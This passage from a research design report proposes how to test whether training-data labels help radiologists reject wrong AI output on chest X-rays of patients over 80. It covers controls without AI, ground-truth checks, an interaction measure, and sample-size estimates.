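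Comparing the second and third groups would show whether error rates work better than a head count. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether matching the information to the patient helps.

The X-rays should come from patients over 80 and from younger patients, with both right and wrong AI output for each age group. The wrong output should be the program's real errors, because invented errors may fall on images that are unusually easy for people to read. At the miss rate in the worked example, researchers would need 120 ill patients over 80 to find 30 real misses, and so about 600 patients over 80 in all. Adding X-rays from a group that is scarce in the training data, but on which the program does well, would show whether the composition label causes needless distrust.

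Every radiologist should also read the X-rays without AI, several weeks earlier, to show how often they make mistakes without it. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024), 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, diagnosed 12 chest X-rays each, with different displays of an AI's answer or with no AI. Where the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its answer were right only 25% to 27% of the time, but physicians without AI were right on only 24% of the same kind of case. The images seem to have been hard for everyone. Without the no-AI readings, the researchers could have blamed all of these errors on over-reliance on the AI. The estimates are imprecise, since each physician read only three X-rays with each display.

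The proposed study should establish the true diagnoses with equal care. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), measured over-reliance fell from 15.6% to 7.8% when researchers replaced the original diagnoses with those of independent radiologists, because some participants who seemed to have accepted an AI error had been right. In all the remaining cases of over-reliance, participants had accepted the AI's failure to detect disease. The study should therefore report missed disease separately from false alarms.

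The researchers could measure outcomes as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does, by counting how often radiologists who first disagree with the AI switch to its answer, with separate counts for right and wrong AI answers. The first answers would come from the readings without AI. Researchers should also ask radiologists what the label means, for example how many "no finding" results in 100 they would expect to be wrong. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) notes that showing a model's confidence helps only if users can interpret the figure, and the same should apply to error rates.

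### Why the key result is an interaction

To show that a label does more than cause general distrust, the study has to find that it lowers acceptance of wrong output more than acceptance of right output. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the label) depends on another (whether the AI is right). It can be written as

*D* = (fall in acceptance of wrong output) − (fall in acceptance of right output).

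The table gives invented results for patients over 80.

| | Accept wrong output | Accept right output | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 60% | 90% | |
| Label that causes general distrust | 50% | 80% | 0 points |
| Label that helps readers find errors | 50% | 90% | 10 points |

The label concerns patients over 80, so *D* should also be larger for them than for younger patients. That comparison involves three factors: the label, whether the AI is right, and the patient's age group.

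Each added factor increases the number of readings the study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of readings of each kind, in each group of radiologists, is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σ*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where the sum covers the acceptance rate *p* of every kind of reading in the comparison. All of the following figures are for a difference of 10 points.

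| Question | Readings of each kind | Total per group of radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Do readers accept less wrong output for patients over 80? | 385 | 385 |
| Is the fall larger than for right output? | 525 | 1,050 |
| Is *D* larger for patients over 80 than for younger patients? | 1,040 | 4,170 |

If each radiologist read 60 X-rays, 15 of each kind, answering the last question would take about 70 radiologists per group, or 280 in total. The formula treats readings as independent, but readings by the same person tend to be alike. A modest correlation of 0.05 between them multiplies the total by 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7, to more than 470 radiologists. Yu and colleagues' study of differences between radiologists included 140 radiologists.

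The effect of a partly successful label would be even harder to detect. If the label lowered acceptance of wrong output by 10 points and of right output by 4, *D* would be 6 points, and answering the second question would take about 1,525 readings of each kind instead of 525. Brick and colleagues had 2,305 participants and still considered their sample too small to test reliably whether the table helped some people more than others.

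A smaller first study could compare just two conditions, the case-matched alert and no label, and count only patients over 80. With 30 right and 30 wrong outputs per radiologist and the same correlation, it would need about 86 radiologists. It could not show whether the alert also changed how radiologists read younger patients' X-rays. Researchers should use several sets of images, because a result from 30 misses may depend on those particular X-rays.

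Tests of the label should also report results by reader skill, measured from the readings without AI, because an average over all readers can hide opposite effects. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an analysis in which older computer-aided detection programs raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating.

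A positive *D* would not by itself justify using the label, because the model's output is right far more often than it is wrong in practice. Among the 154 "no finding" results for patients over 80, for example, if radiologists rejected an extra 10% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones, they would catch one more pneumonia and raise about six more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the missed disease is and what happens after a false alarm.

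A reader study lasting a few sessions can't show whether radiologists would still notice the label a year later. In the pulmonary embolism study, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's alerts in the first year and 12% by the second, either because they had learned that the alerts were usually right or because they had become less critical. The health system introduced that program at its eight sites in stages over three years. A hospital group could introduce a label the same way and compare sites that already had it with those that didn't. Missed disease would be difficult to count, since only 3.8% of patients in the embolism study had another scan within 30 days.
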